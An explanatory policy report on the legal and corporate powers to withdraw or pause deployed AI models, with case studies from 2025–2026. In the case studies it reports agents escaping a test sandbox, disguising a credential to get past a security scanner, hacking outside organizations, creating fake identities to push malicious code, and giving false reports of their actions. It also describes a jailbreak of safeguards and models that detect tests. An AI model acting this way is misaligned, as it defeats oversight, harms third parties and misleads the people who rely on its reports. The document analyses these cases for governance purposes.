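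This is the closest European equivalent of the emergency power that an American health secretary used against phenformin. The main difference is that the Commission has to point to an apparent breach as well as a danger. In practice this may not matter much for the most capable models. Their developers have a duty to assess and reduce systemic risks, so leaving a serious known danger in place would probably be a breach.

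The July rules also let the Commission's evaluators demand the same access to a model that the company's own employees have, including access to its weights. The Commission can make the company turn off any logging that would reveal what the evaluators did. Turning off logging is useful when the suspected fault is deception, because a company that saw the tests could train the model to pass them. It does not prevent the model from detecting tests on its own.

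### What the Commission has done so far

The Commission's powers over general-purpose models took effect on August 2, 2026. Shortly before then, a law called the AI Omnibus amended the Act to postpone the main requirements for high-risk AI systems but did not change this date, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026).

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24 (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). On September 11, a journalist asked the Commission about the incidents involving OpenAI's agents, and spokesman Thomas Regnier replied that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models "in extreme cases and where necessary" (Cornelißen, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, 2026). By mid-October, the EU was investigating both OpenAI and Anthropic over agents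 that had hacked outside organizations, according to Euronews (*EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*, 2026).

In November the Commission was still gathering facts. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), it asked the two companies how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed in response. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. In an open letter, three civil society groups, joined by several researchers and members of the European Parliament, urged the EU to use all its powers, up to removal from the market.

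*‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents. One difficulty is that the models escaped from test environments. Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on an unreleased research model, and the Commission cannot withdraw a model that was never on the market. The rest ran on a version of GPT-5.6 Sol that lacked some of its usual safeguards. GPT-5.6 Sol was on sale, but the attack is weaker evidence about the version that customers used.

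The AI Office is also likely to try persuasion first. In *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the Commission calls technical talks with companies its "first tool of choice" and reserves its formal powers for cases where talks are not enough. The office may have little alternative, because the unit that oversees the most capable models is small, according to Christoph, who cites a recommendation that the EU expand it to at least 160 people by 2030. The open letter criticizes the Act for basing its most demanding duties on what companies declare about themselves, and calls for the EU to build the capacity to verify those declarations.

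### When a company's own safety case fails

The EU's voluntary code of practice is more specific than the Act about when a company should pull a model. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have all signed it, but Meta has not. The safety chapter, the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), works in four steps:

1. The company decides in advance how much systemic risk is acceptable. It usually does this by defining levels of capability, and it has to add a safety margin for errors in its tests and for safeguards that might fail.
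2. Before release, it writes down why the model's risk is acceptable, and which foreseeable conditions would make that reasoning fail.
3. After release, it updates this report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has seriously undermined the reasoning.
4. If the risk is no longer acceptable, or soon will not be, the company restricts, withdraws or recalls the model "as necessary", adds safeguards and repeats the assessment before going ahead.

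The grounds for an update in step 3 include serious incidents and near misses, even if they involved only a similar model. They also include evidence that the original tests do not predict real behavior. For example, if a model were found to have recognized most of its safety tests as tests, the company would have to reconsider its reasoning even if the model had not harmed anyone.

As under the American rule for drugs, an AI model can be withdrawn because the case for its safety no longer holds, without proof that it is dangerous. But the company judges the case for its own model and decides how much risk is acceptable, whereas the FDA judges the case for a drug.

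The code sets few deadlines for this. The company should update its report within "a reasonable amount of time", and then has five business days to give the AI Office access to the new version. It must normally send an update on its most capable models at least every six months. The code does not limit how long a company may take to decide whether a model's risk is still acceptable, so a company that investigates slowly could leave a dangerous model in use for months without clearly breaking any promise.

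### An export rule as an off switch

A June 2026 executive order by President Trump called for a voluntary framework under which companies give the US government access to their top models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement and concerns new models, so it gives the government no power over models already in use. As of early November, the administration was refusing to release information about the framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026), so outsiders know little about how it operates.

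The government has also used export controls against a deployed model. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department told Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. The department used an "is informed" letter, a notice to one company that it needs a license for a particular export. Rozenshtein (2026) explains in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that such a letter takes effect at once, without the public consultation that a new rule normally requires. The department had used these letters to block sales of advanced chips to China, but had never before used export controls to cut off access to an AI model.

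The letter put the burden on Anthropic, since access was illegal unless the department granted a license. The Secretary who suspended phenformin also acted before a hearing, but he had to find an imminent hazard, and he published his reasons. The department sent its letter in secret, and the public saw the text only because Bloomberg published it four days later.

The legal basis is doubtful. Export rules cover sending controlled technology abroad and "releasing" it to a foreigner inside the United States. Giving a foreign employee the model's weights would probably count as a release, but users of a served model receive only its answers.

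An essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, argues that calling this a release is "a considerable stretch". The department said in 2016 that potential access to a technology is not a release, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. Rozenshtein adds that the House of Representatives passed a bill in January to extend export controls to remote use, which suggests members doubted that existing law covered it.

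The department has two possible replies:

- A foreign company could ask the model a huge number of questions and train its own model on the answers, which would copy some of the technology. The Harvard essay responds that people can also reconstruct a program's source code from the version that computers run, yet the rule on releases to foreigners excludes that version.
- Some answers, such as working code for a cyberattack, might themselves be controlled technology. Rozenshtein finds this arguable. But it would justify blocking those answers, and a ban on all use would make sense only if Anthropic's filters did not work. The government and Anthropic disagreed about exactly that.

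The letter also cited a rule about military intelligence uses by people from a few listed countries, including Russia and China, but the letter applied to foreigners from every country and did not identify any such use. A lawsuit filed on June 23 challenged the department's reading of "release". The export statute exempts these decisions from the usual law on court review of federal agencies, so anyone who sues over such a letter is mostly limited to arguing that the department exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution. The models returned on July 1, which removed much of the pressure to settle the question.

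Critics accept that a government may need to stop a dangerous model but object to this method. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* points out that the department acted without formal testing or an agreed threshold for what is too dangerous. Days before the letter arrived, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had proposed letting the government block a model if outside assessment showed unacceptable risks, with protection against arbitrary or political decisions.

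Export law is also a poor fit for deception. Suppose a model invents bank balances for American customers. The harm has nothing to do with foreigners or national security, so the government could not honestly use the export rules to address it.

### Consumer protection law

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has a better claim to jurisdiction over such a case, because it can act against unfair or deceptive business practices in almost any industry. Under federal law, a practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid, and if benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh that injury. This standard is close to the benefit-risk test for drugs.

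The FTC has already used its powers to remove software. In 2021 it required the photo app Everalbum to delete face recognition models built from users' photos without proper consent. In 2023 it banned the pharmacy chain Rite Aid from using face recognition for security for five years, after the system wrongly flagged customers as shoplifters.

These cases were about companies' conduct, and both companies agreed to settle. If a company advertised its chatbot as honest while knowing that the chatbot invented bank balances, the FTC could probably show deception. It would have more trouble if the company had not known. The FTC would have to prove its case, which can take years if the company fights, but it can ask a federal court for a temporary ban in the meantime.

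California's SB 53 requires AI developers to publish safety plans and submit reports, and the attorney general can seek penalties for violations, but the law does not give any state office the power to order a model withdrawn.

### Bills before Congress

Members of Congress have proposed several laws that would give the government clearer power. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) compares three, the FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE AI Acts. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) describes a rival draft that Anthropic had been circulating. Mills's *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (2026) covers a bill by Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner. None of these proposals had become law by early December.

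| Proposal | Main features |
|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Representative Lori Trahan) | The government could block dangerous models, but the bill sets no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | Developers would need approval before releasing an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators would work inside AI companies; developers would be liable for unintended actions that harm others; most measures would start after 18 months |
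| Anthropic's draft | The government could block a model only by showing a court that it poses an imminent catastrophic risk |
| Schatz-Warner bill | A permanent AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department; fines of up to $250,000 per violation per day |

The MONITOR Act comes closest to drug approval. A company that needs permission to release a model has to convince the regulator, so doubt counts against release. Once the model is on sale, however, somebody has to reopen the question of whether to allow it, and approval can make that harder because customers have come to depend on the model. The FRONTIER Act includes a power to block "dangerous" models but no binding standards for using it, so the regulator and the courts would have to decide how much danger justifies blocking a model.

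Anthropic's draft would put the whole burden on the government and add two requirements that drug law usually does not have. The government would need to persuade a judge before acting, and the danger would have to be both imminent and catastrophic. Few of the deceptions described so far would qualify. For example, a model that invents permission to delete files can seriously harm its users without threatening a catastrophe.

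The standard could also be too high when a model might cause a catastrophe. Suppose keeping a dangerous model in use would be 99 times as bad as withdrawing a safe one. By the formula for an evidence threshold, the government should withdraw the model once the chance that it is dangerous exceeds 1%. If judges required danger to be more likely than not, the model would stay in use even if that chance were between 1% and 50%.

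The Fable 5 letter showed how easily an agency can shut off a widely used product on evidence its users cannot see. A judge is a real protection against that, but a court can protect a company without such a high standard of evidence. The law could let the government suspend a model for a few weeks on moderate evidence and require stronger evidence to continue. Safety advocates called Anthropic's draft weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Anthropic promised to rewrite a different part of the draft, the one that would override some state laws.

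### What companies have promised

Since no government has a well-tested power to withdraw an AI model, the decision usually belongs to the developer. The largest developers publish frameworks for handling severe risks, but these focus mainly on whether to release a model, not when to withdraw one.

Under its *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026 version), OpenAI will not deploy a model whose remaining risk is too high without further safeguards. The company also records the foreseeable conditions under which its reasons for accepting the risk might no longer hold, as the European code requires. But the framework states no trigger for withdrawing a model already in use. After an incident, response teams investigate and "if necessary, take action to mitigate and contain" it, which could mean anything from adding a filter to shutting the model down completely.

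The framework does cover deception, as part of the risk that humans lose control of a model. It has three tiers:

- A model in the lowest tier deceives only in narrow situations that testers set up with heavy prompting.
- A model in the middle tier can reliably avoid detection across many kinds of evaluation, including monitoring of its written reasoning.
- A model in the top tier is so stealthy that such monitoring cannot reliably detect or rule out an escape from human control.

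OpenAI describes most of this scale as exploratory. The tiers mainly measure what a model can do, not how often it does it. Two models equally able to hide their actions would fall into the same tier even if one never did so and the other did so every day. That difference may matter more than the tier in a decision about a deployed model.

Anthropic's policy of May 2025, since replaced, had a more definite rule. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) compares that policy with other company frameworks from the same year. Anthropic promised to take interim measures if a model turned out to need stronger safeguards than it had. If those measures were not enough, it would take the model out of use and replace it with a less capable one until the safeguards were ready. The rule applied to dangerous abilities without adequate protection, so it would not necessarily have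 covered a model caught deceiving people. Google DeepMind's framework of September 2025 concentrated on safety reviews before launch.

American law may discourage companies from making firmer promises. SB 53 requires large developers to follow their own published frameworks, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. If a company promised to withdraw any model whose rate of confirmed deception exceeded a set limit, it could be penalized for hesitating. A violation would be hard to prove if the company had promised only to take appropriate action. A law that required every large developer to state what would trigger a withdrawal would remove the advantage of staying vague.

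### How strong a company's evidence is

If developers decide whether their own models stay in use, outsiders need some way to check their reasoning. In October 2026 METR, the evaluation group that also investigated the Hugging Face attack, published one such check, *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic had claimed that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (models pursuing aims their developers did not intend) was low as of July 2026.

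METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. It gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

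The argument that a model is safe because its abilities are limited weakens as models become more capable. It can also fail for an existing model if someone gives it better tools. Under the European code, such a gain in ability would be a reason to reassess the model. A company that relied on this argument would therefore need to remeasure a model's abilities whenever it changed the model or the tools available to it.

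The review also shows how heavily the outcome depends on who has the burden of proof. Under a rule like the one for drugs, a regulator could argue that nobody had shown these models to be safe. Under Anthropic's draft bill, the government would almost certainly lose, because the reviewers thought the risk was probably low. Withdrawing the models on this evidence would have caused large and certain losses to prevent a harm that METR considered unlikely. But ignoring the review would leave the same weak methods in place for the next, more capable model.

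Anthropic could improve its evidence while its models stayed in use, but METR cannot require it to. The AI Office has some power over models on the European market, since it can demand the withheld examples and run its own evaluation.

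## AI models that have been pulled or paused

Developers interrupted access to deployed models at least three times between April 2025 and the summer of 2026. OpenAI rolled back an update that made ChatGPT flatter its users, and later paused a model that only its own staff could use. Anthropic switched off Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 after an order from the US government. In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra before any customer had used it.

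### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, GPT-4o was the default model in ChatGPT, which about 500 million people used each week. OpenAI retrained GPT-4o every few months, partly to adjust its personality. An update that reached all users on April 25 made the model sycophantic, or too eager to please. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. VentureBeat (2025) described widespread complaints, including that the model supported delusions.

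Sycophancy counts as deception in the broad sense, because someone who is told that a hopeless business plan is brilliant ends up with a false belief. OpenAI called such answers "overly supportive but disingenuous" in its first statement on the matter, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. But the model did not need a hidden aim to give them, because its training had rewarded them.

During training, the model wrote answers, reward signals scored them, and high-scoring answers became more likely. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. People sometimes prefer answers that agree with them, and OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main signal, which had held flattery back. Changes involving memory and newer data may have contributed. Each change had looked good when OpenAI tested it separately, but the combination may have caused the problem, much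 as two drugs that are safe alone can be dangerous together.

Before OpenAI released the update, some of the experts who spend time talking with each new model said that this one "felt" slightly off. But the results looked good in OpenAI's standard tests and in an A/B test, in which a small group of users tries the new version and the company compares the results with those for the old one. Staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy for a while, but none of the tests before release measured it. OpenAI released the update because the users in the A/B test seemed to like it, and later called this the wrong decision.

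The A/B test could not have settled whether the update was safe. It measured whether users liked the answers, and flattering answers tend to score well on that. It was also small, so it could easily miss rare harms. If the update led 1 user in 10,000 into a seriously harmful decision, a test on 10,000 people would include about one such case, and that person might well have pressed thumbs-up. Among 500 million users there would be 50,000 cases. Like a doctor's case report, the testers' unease came without a rate or a control group, but it pointed to the right problem.

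OpenAI monitored early use and user feedback over the weekend and by Sunday, April 27, had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the flattery quickly. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours because OpenAI wanted to avoid new faults. Free users got the older version back before paying users, according to The Decoder (2025). About four days passed between the full release and the full rollback, whereas drug withdrawals usually take years.

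OpenAI did not publish the number of complaints or an estimate of how many people the update had harmed. It probably needed neither to decide on a rollback, because the previous version was ready and did nearly the same job. Users would have lost little if the complaints had been exaggerated. If keeping a harmful update is 19 times as bad as rolling back a harmless one, any probability of harm above 5% justifies the rollback.

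The same reasoning applied before the release, when waiting would have had even fewer downsides. OpenAI drew roughly this lesson. It promised to test for sycophancy and to let problems such as deception block a launch even when it could not measure them exactly. Until then it had used its tests for deception mostly to track progress. The promise covered launches but not models already in use. OpenAI also said it was testing fixes, but it set no conditions for bringing the same update back.

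### The model that only OpenAI's staff could use

OpenAI disclosed the second case on July 20, 2026, in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*. The company had built a model to work alone for very long periods, and the model had already disproved a well-known mathematical conjecture. A limited number of staff used it under monitoring and found that the persistence that made it good at hard problems also led it to do things nobody had authorized.

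OpenAI describes two incidents. In one, the model was working on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. Its instructions were to post the results only on Slack, a workplace chat service, but the contest's rules required entrants to post on GitHub, a public code-sharing site. The model followed the contest's rules and spent an hour finding a way out of the closed test environment that was supposed to stop it, whereas earlier models had given up at that point.

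Conflicting instructions could explain why the model chose GitHub, but not why it broke through a barrier to get there. Pausing a model prevents it from acting again but cannot undo the release of what it has already made public. OpenAI quickly closed the post, but other entrants had already seen the method, and six later record-setting entries cite it.

In the other incident, the model tried to obtain private answers that other systems had submitted to a test. A security scanner detected a login credential and blocked the attempt, so the model disguised the credential and told the user it was doing so to get around the scanner. This was a serious breach of its limits but hardly deception of the user. Telling the user also made the behavior easy to diagnose, since each step might have passed for ordinary work if the model had hidden its purpose.

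OpenAI did not publish the length of the pause or the total number of incidents, so outsiders cannot tell whether the pause followed a few incidents or hundreds. The decision to pause was probably easy because only some staff lost access and the model's unusual abilities would remain after a repair.

During the pause, OpenAI turned the incidents into new tests. It also found that its models became worse at retaining instructions during long tasks, and trained this model to retain them better. It then built a monitor that reviews the whole sequence of a model's actions. For example, an agent with permission to read a confidential file and send messages might send the file to a stranger, a combination nobody had approved. When the monitor detects a possible case like this, it can stop the session and prompt the user to review it.

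Before restoring access, OpenAI put the model, with the new safeguards, back into a small set of situations where it had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misconduct than before, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low severity.

This check was sensible but limited. If 30 replays contained no serious miss, the rule of three would still allow a serious miss in up to 10% of similar episodes. OpenAI had also used these incidents to design the safeguards, so success on them may overstate how well the safeguards handle new ones. Fazl Barez, an AI governance researcher at Oxford, similarly wanted evidence that an improvement to a later OpenAI model holds beyond the tests where the problem first appeared, according to the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*. A company could get some of that evidence by building its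 safeguards from half of the incidents and testing them on the other half.

The severity ratings are also debatable. In one "low-severity" case, the model issued a command that would have shut down every program it had permission to stop on one machine, but the command timed out. The standard for drug reactions counts a threat to life as serious, and by that standard OpenAI should rate the command by what it could have done. The low rating may still be right, since the damage would have been limited to one machine.

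OpenAI then restored limited access under continued monitoring, and several weeks later reported no serious circumvention of the safeguards. Natalizumab also returned with limited access and monitoring, and its risk later proved higher than first estimated. A few weeks without a reported serious circumvention are therefore only modest reassurance about a model that can work for weeks on a single task.

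OpenAI has paused other work on weaker evidence. After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, OpenAI stopped some training of its most advanced models for two weeks and held back one large training run until August 28. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that in August the company also paused internal activities that fell short of stricter security requirements, because it could not rule out that its upcoming Astra model had "critical" hacking abilities. Being unable to rule out a danger is a much lower standard than having observed one, and it resembles the American rule that a drug can lose its approval when it is no longer shown to be safe.

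### Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The suspension of Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 concerned misuse by people, not deception by the models. Anthropic released both on June 9, 2026. They share an underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small number of trusted partners for defending computer systems.

Researchers at Amazon then found a jailbreak, a way to get past Fable 5's safeguards. With the right prompts, the model identified several weaknesses in software and, in one case, wrote code that showed how to exploit one. The government learned of Amazon's report, and at 5:21 p.m. on June 12, Anthropic received the Commerce Department's export-control order. The company reportedly had as little as ninety minutes to comply (Atlantic Council, *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*,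 2026). It suspended both models for everyone that evening, three days after Fable 5 became available.

The government presented the order as a last resort. In Rozenshtein's summary, David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead AI adviser, said that a trusted partner of both sides had demonstrated a jailbreak that enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". By Sacks's account, the administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or pull the model, and Anthropic refused because it put its consumer product ahead of safety. An unnamed White House official told Politico that the order came "after begging them for hours to work with us".

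Anthropic considered the jailbreak minor. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that many less capable models could find the same weaknesses. Every other model Anthropic tested, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5 and models from two other developers, could also reproduce the code that exploited one of these weaknesses. Anthropic concluded that the technique had exposed only routine defensive work, which its filters blocked as a precaution.

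This finding matters because the relevant harm is what Fable 5 adds to the tools attackers already have. The painkiller in the earlier example became harder to justify when a safer drug appeared. Here the alternative weakens the case for withdrawal, because an attacker who lost Fable 5 could have gotten the same help from GPT-5.5. The government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable hacking abilities, so its order would have prevented little of this particular harm.

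But Anthropic's tests covered only what the Amazon researchers had obtained, so they could not show what else the technique might unlock. Like a single decisive case for a drug, one demonstration proves that the safeguards can be bypassed but does not show how far the danger extends. If the same prompts had also worked for attacks that only Fable 5 could carry out, the comparison with weaker models would have been irrelevant. Anthropic says the prompts exposed no such ability, and the government did not publicly disclose any specific threat that would contradict this.

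Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, so it had little obvious reason to exaggerate the finding. Anthropic had a strong commercial reason to play it down. The closest to a neutral judge was the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of the Commerce Department that tests AI models. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers examined both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If that is accurate, the department's own experts came to think highly of the safeguards that were in place when it issued its order, and it would have been better to consult them first.

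### How the two models returned

On June 26 the government approved the return of Mythos 5 to a group of American companies and federal agencies. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that the group had more than 100 members. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on July 1, nineteen days after the order.

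Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that detects and blocks dangerous requests. It stops the technique from Amazon's report in over 99% of cases, and blocked requests go to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. An attacker who can keep trying could still get through. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts would be about 63%. Anthropic responds that the few responses that get through may not be detailed enough to help an attacker.

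The return also depended on promises. In the letter that lifted the controls, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, coordinate with the government on future models and report malicious activity. Mythos 5 was to remain limited to approved American organizations. The two sides negotiated these terms in private, so other developers cannot tell whether the classifier or the promises alone would have been enough.

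The Atlantic Council article proposes a stricter procedure. Before suspending a widely used model, the government would have to put its finding of broad, ongoing harm in writing, and congressional committees would receive it within 48 hours. The order would lapse after thirty days unless new evidence supported it. The time limit would not have shortened this suspension, but Congress would have seen the evidence by mid-June.

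### What the suspension cost

Customers lost access to Fable 5 for nineteen days, though they could still use older models. The new classifier then caused a smaller but lasting disruption by blocking more harmless requests during ordinary programming. Anthropic did not publish how many more, so it is impossible to say whether the extra protection was worth the disruption.

Security experts complained the loudest. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, organized an open letter asking the government to reverse the order. Nearly 150 security leaders signed it, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). They feared that American companies would stop building tools that help defenders find and fix weaknesses. Edgard Capdevielle, who runs the security company Nozomi Networks, told SC Media that policy binds only defenders, and that attackers probably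 already have models almost as powerful.

This argument is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's. If weaker models could do everything in Amazon's report, defenders could have used those models for the same work, and losing Fable 5 would have done them little harm. They would have lost much more on difficult tasks that only Mythos 5 could handle, but those are also the tasks for which attackers would most want it. Weighing the two properly would have required estimates of the loss to defenders and the danger from attackers on the same tasks, which neither side published.

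Nobody has counted the weaknesses that went unrepaired during those nineteen days either. Drug regulators facing a similar gap sometimes keep a product available to the patients who need it most. The June 26 approval did this for some American defenders. Since Mythos 5 was already limited to a few known partners, the government could probably have made this exception on the first day.

### GPT-6.1 Astra, a release that never happened

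Zeff (2026) broke the news of the fourth decision on September 28 in the Wall Street Journal article *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*. OpenAI had planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October. The model was better than its predecessors at finishing difficult tasks without help. But Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said it was less honest than GPT-6 Astra about what it had or had not done. She said it was also more likely to go ahead without asking the user for permission, at times using outside tools and services when this might be unsafe.

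News outlets described the decision differently. NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026), an Associated Press story, called it a delay, while Zeff wrote that OpenAI was scrapping the release and would focus on the safety of future models. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, wrote that the model was trying to hide the truth about its actions, which goes further than Zeff's account of what Jain said. A model can also give a false report because it lost track of a long task, and the public evidence does not show whether GPT-6.1 Astra did so for that reason or to hide what it had done.

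OpenAI's own researchers made the judgment, and the company announced it without giving rates or the number of cases. Jain said only that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" and that OpenAI had to balance the model's greater persistence against unauthorized behavior. Several researchers welcomed the decision in comments to the Science Media Centre. Barez added that such choices should not depend only on a company's voluntary process. Andrea Baronchelli, who studies complex systems in London, compared releasing the model to selling a car whose brakes sometimes fail, but also noted that the published information does not show how likely the model was to cause harm.

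The cancellation fits OpenAI's promise after the GPT-4o episode that deception would block a launch. In 2025 the company had released an update because users liked it, despite its testers' doubts, but in 2026 it held back a more capable model because of its test results, at some commercial cost.

### Whether a released model would have gone too

The same findings might not have led to GPT-6.1 Astra's removal if customers had already been using it. OpenAI has put models with similar faults on sale. It later built a test, based on the Hugging Face incident, of whether a model attacks targets it has no permission to attack when its task is difficult or impossible. When tested without the public product's safeguards, the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time, and GPT-6 Astra never did. OpenAI presented the 48% figure to show how much GPT-6 Astra had improved, not as a reason to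 withdraw GPT-5.6 Sol.

Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* cites a simulation of 54,218 tasks in which a monitor raised 73 serious flags for GPT-5.6 Sol and still raised 34, or about 6 per 10,000 tasks, for the improved model, GPT-6 Astra. So OpenAI does not require a model to be free of serious misconduct. GPT-6.1 Astra failed because it was worse than the model it would have replaced. It may still have been better than GPT-5.6 Sol, but OpenAI has not published the figures needed to compare them.

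Comparing a model with its predecessor works well for release decisions, because customers who do not get the new model keep the old one. After release, the loss from pulling the model grows as people build their work around it. If releasing a harmful model would be nine times as bad as holding back a good one, the threshold for holding a model back before launch is a 10% chance that it is harmful. If customers' dependence then triples the loss from pulling a good model, the threshold rises to 25%. A model with a 20% chance of being harmful would therefore be held back before launch but kept in use afterward.

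The timing of the discovery would therefore have mattered a lot. In the first few days, OpenAI could have gone back to GPT-6 Astra as easily as it went back to the earlier version of GPT-4o, and it probably would have. Six months later, it would more likely have added safeguards or told customers to check the model's reports. Drug regulators' experience with warnings suggests that many customers would not have checked.

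### Deception as a reason to pull a model

Of the three interruptions of deployed models, only the GPT-4o rollback responded to deception, in this case flattery, which is a mild and unusually visible form. Millions of people could see that the model praised everything. If it had instead made one convincing false claim in every thousand answers, most users would not have noticed, and OpenAI would have had far less reason to act that weekend.

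Fable 5's problem was visible in a different way, because a tester could show it to officials on demand. Deception that occurs in a few tasks out of 10,000 is much harder to demonstrate. So far, models may therefore have been pulled or paused more because their faults were easy to see than because those faults were the most dangerous.

The clearest deception by deployed models in 2026 occurred during AISI's hacking exercise in late July. AISI recorded 19 unsanctioned actions by Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol (Axios, *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing*, 2026). AI agents tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and created fake online identities to pressure the person in charge to accept it (Dunton, *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing*, 2026).

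Mythos 5 had been back in use for about a month by then. As far as the published terms show, the government had not required any test for this kind of conduct before allowing the model to return. The new classifier targeted a way for users to get help with hacking and was not meant to stop a model from deceiving strangers on its own initiative. A suspension gives investigators time to look for other faults in a model, but in June both sides focused on the one Amazon had found.

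| | GPT-4o update | OpenAI's long-running model | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | GPT-6.1 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who could use it | All ChatGPT users | Some OpenAI staff | The public; trusted partners for Mythos 5 | Nobody outside testing |
| Problem | Flattery and harmful agreement | Unauthorized actions | A way for users to get past the safeguards | False reports of its actions; unauthorized actions |
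| Published observations | Complaints, but no count | Two main incidents, but no total | One report from Amazon | No count |
| Who judged | OpenAI | OpenAI | Commerce Department | OpenAI |
| Main trade-off | Users' approval against harm to some of them | Persistence against control | Risk of cyberattacks against loss of access | Greater ability against honesty and control |
| Action | Rollback | Suspension | Suspension | Cancelled release |
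| Time | About 4 days from full release to full rollback | Not published | 19 days; about 14 for some Mythos 5 users | Stopped before launch |
| Basis for return | None announced; the older version took over | New tests, retraining, monitoring and replays | New classifier and an agreement with the government | None announced |

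## Setting a threshold for pulling a model

OpenAI and the Commerce Department never published how much evidence would make them pull a model. A simple calculation can give a rough answer if the person deciding puts numbers on the possible losses. The rule below and its figures are illustrative, and no regulator or developer uses them.

### A rule with three numbers

Suppose a developer finds that a deployed model has deceived someone. Three quantities matter:

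- *p* is the probability that the behavior reflects a lasting hazard, meaning one that will go on threatening serious harm while the model stays in use.
- *H* is the harm to expect over the next year if the model stays in use and the hazard is real.
- *B* is the benefit that people would lose over that year if the developer pulled the model. It leaves out anything they could get from a substitute, such as the previous version.

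Pulling the model costs *B* whether or not the hazard is real. Keeping it costs *H*, but only if the hazard is real. The developer should therefore pull the model when

*p* × *H* > *B*

or, equivalently, when *p* is greater than *B* / *H*. If *B* is 10 and *H* is 1,000, the threshold is 1%.

This agrees with the earlier formula for an evidence threshold, *W* / (*W* + *K*). The loss from withdrawing a safe model, *W*, is *B*. The loss from keeping a dangerous one, *K*, is *H* − *B*, because people still get the model's benefits while it does harm.

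### Adding a restriction

The developer can usually restrict the model instead of pulling it. Suppose the developer could make the model ask a person before every important action, and this would prevent 90% of the harm but remove 20% of the benefit.

| Action | Expected loss | If *p* is 0.1% | If *p* is 1% | If *p* is 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 1,000*p* | 1 | 10 | 200 |
| Restrict | 2 + 100*p* | 2.1 | 3 | 22 |
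| Pull | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

Restricting the model is better than doing nothing once *p* is above about 0.2%, but pulling it is better than restricting it only when *p* is above 8%. A good restriction therefore makes withdrawal much harder to justify, as limited access and blood tests did for natalizumab.

For a restriction that prevents a share *e* of the harm and costs a share *c* of the benefit, the two thresholds are:

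restrict when *p* > *cB* / *eH*

pull when *p* > (1 − *c*)*B* / [(1 − *e*)*H*]

How much evidence it takes to reach these thresholds depends on where *p* starts. Evidence changes the odds as follows:

new odds = old odds × (chance of this evidence if the hazard is real / chance of it if not)

Suppose the developer put the chance of a lasting hazard at 0.1% before the discovery, or odds of 1 to 999. To justify the restriction, the evidence has to be about twice as likely if the hazard is real as if it is not. Withdrawal requires a ratio of about 87. One suspicious transcript might justify the restriction but would rarely justify withdrawal.

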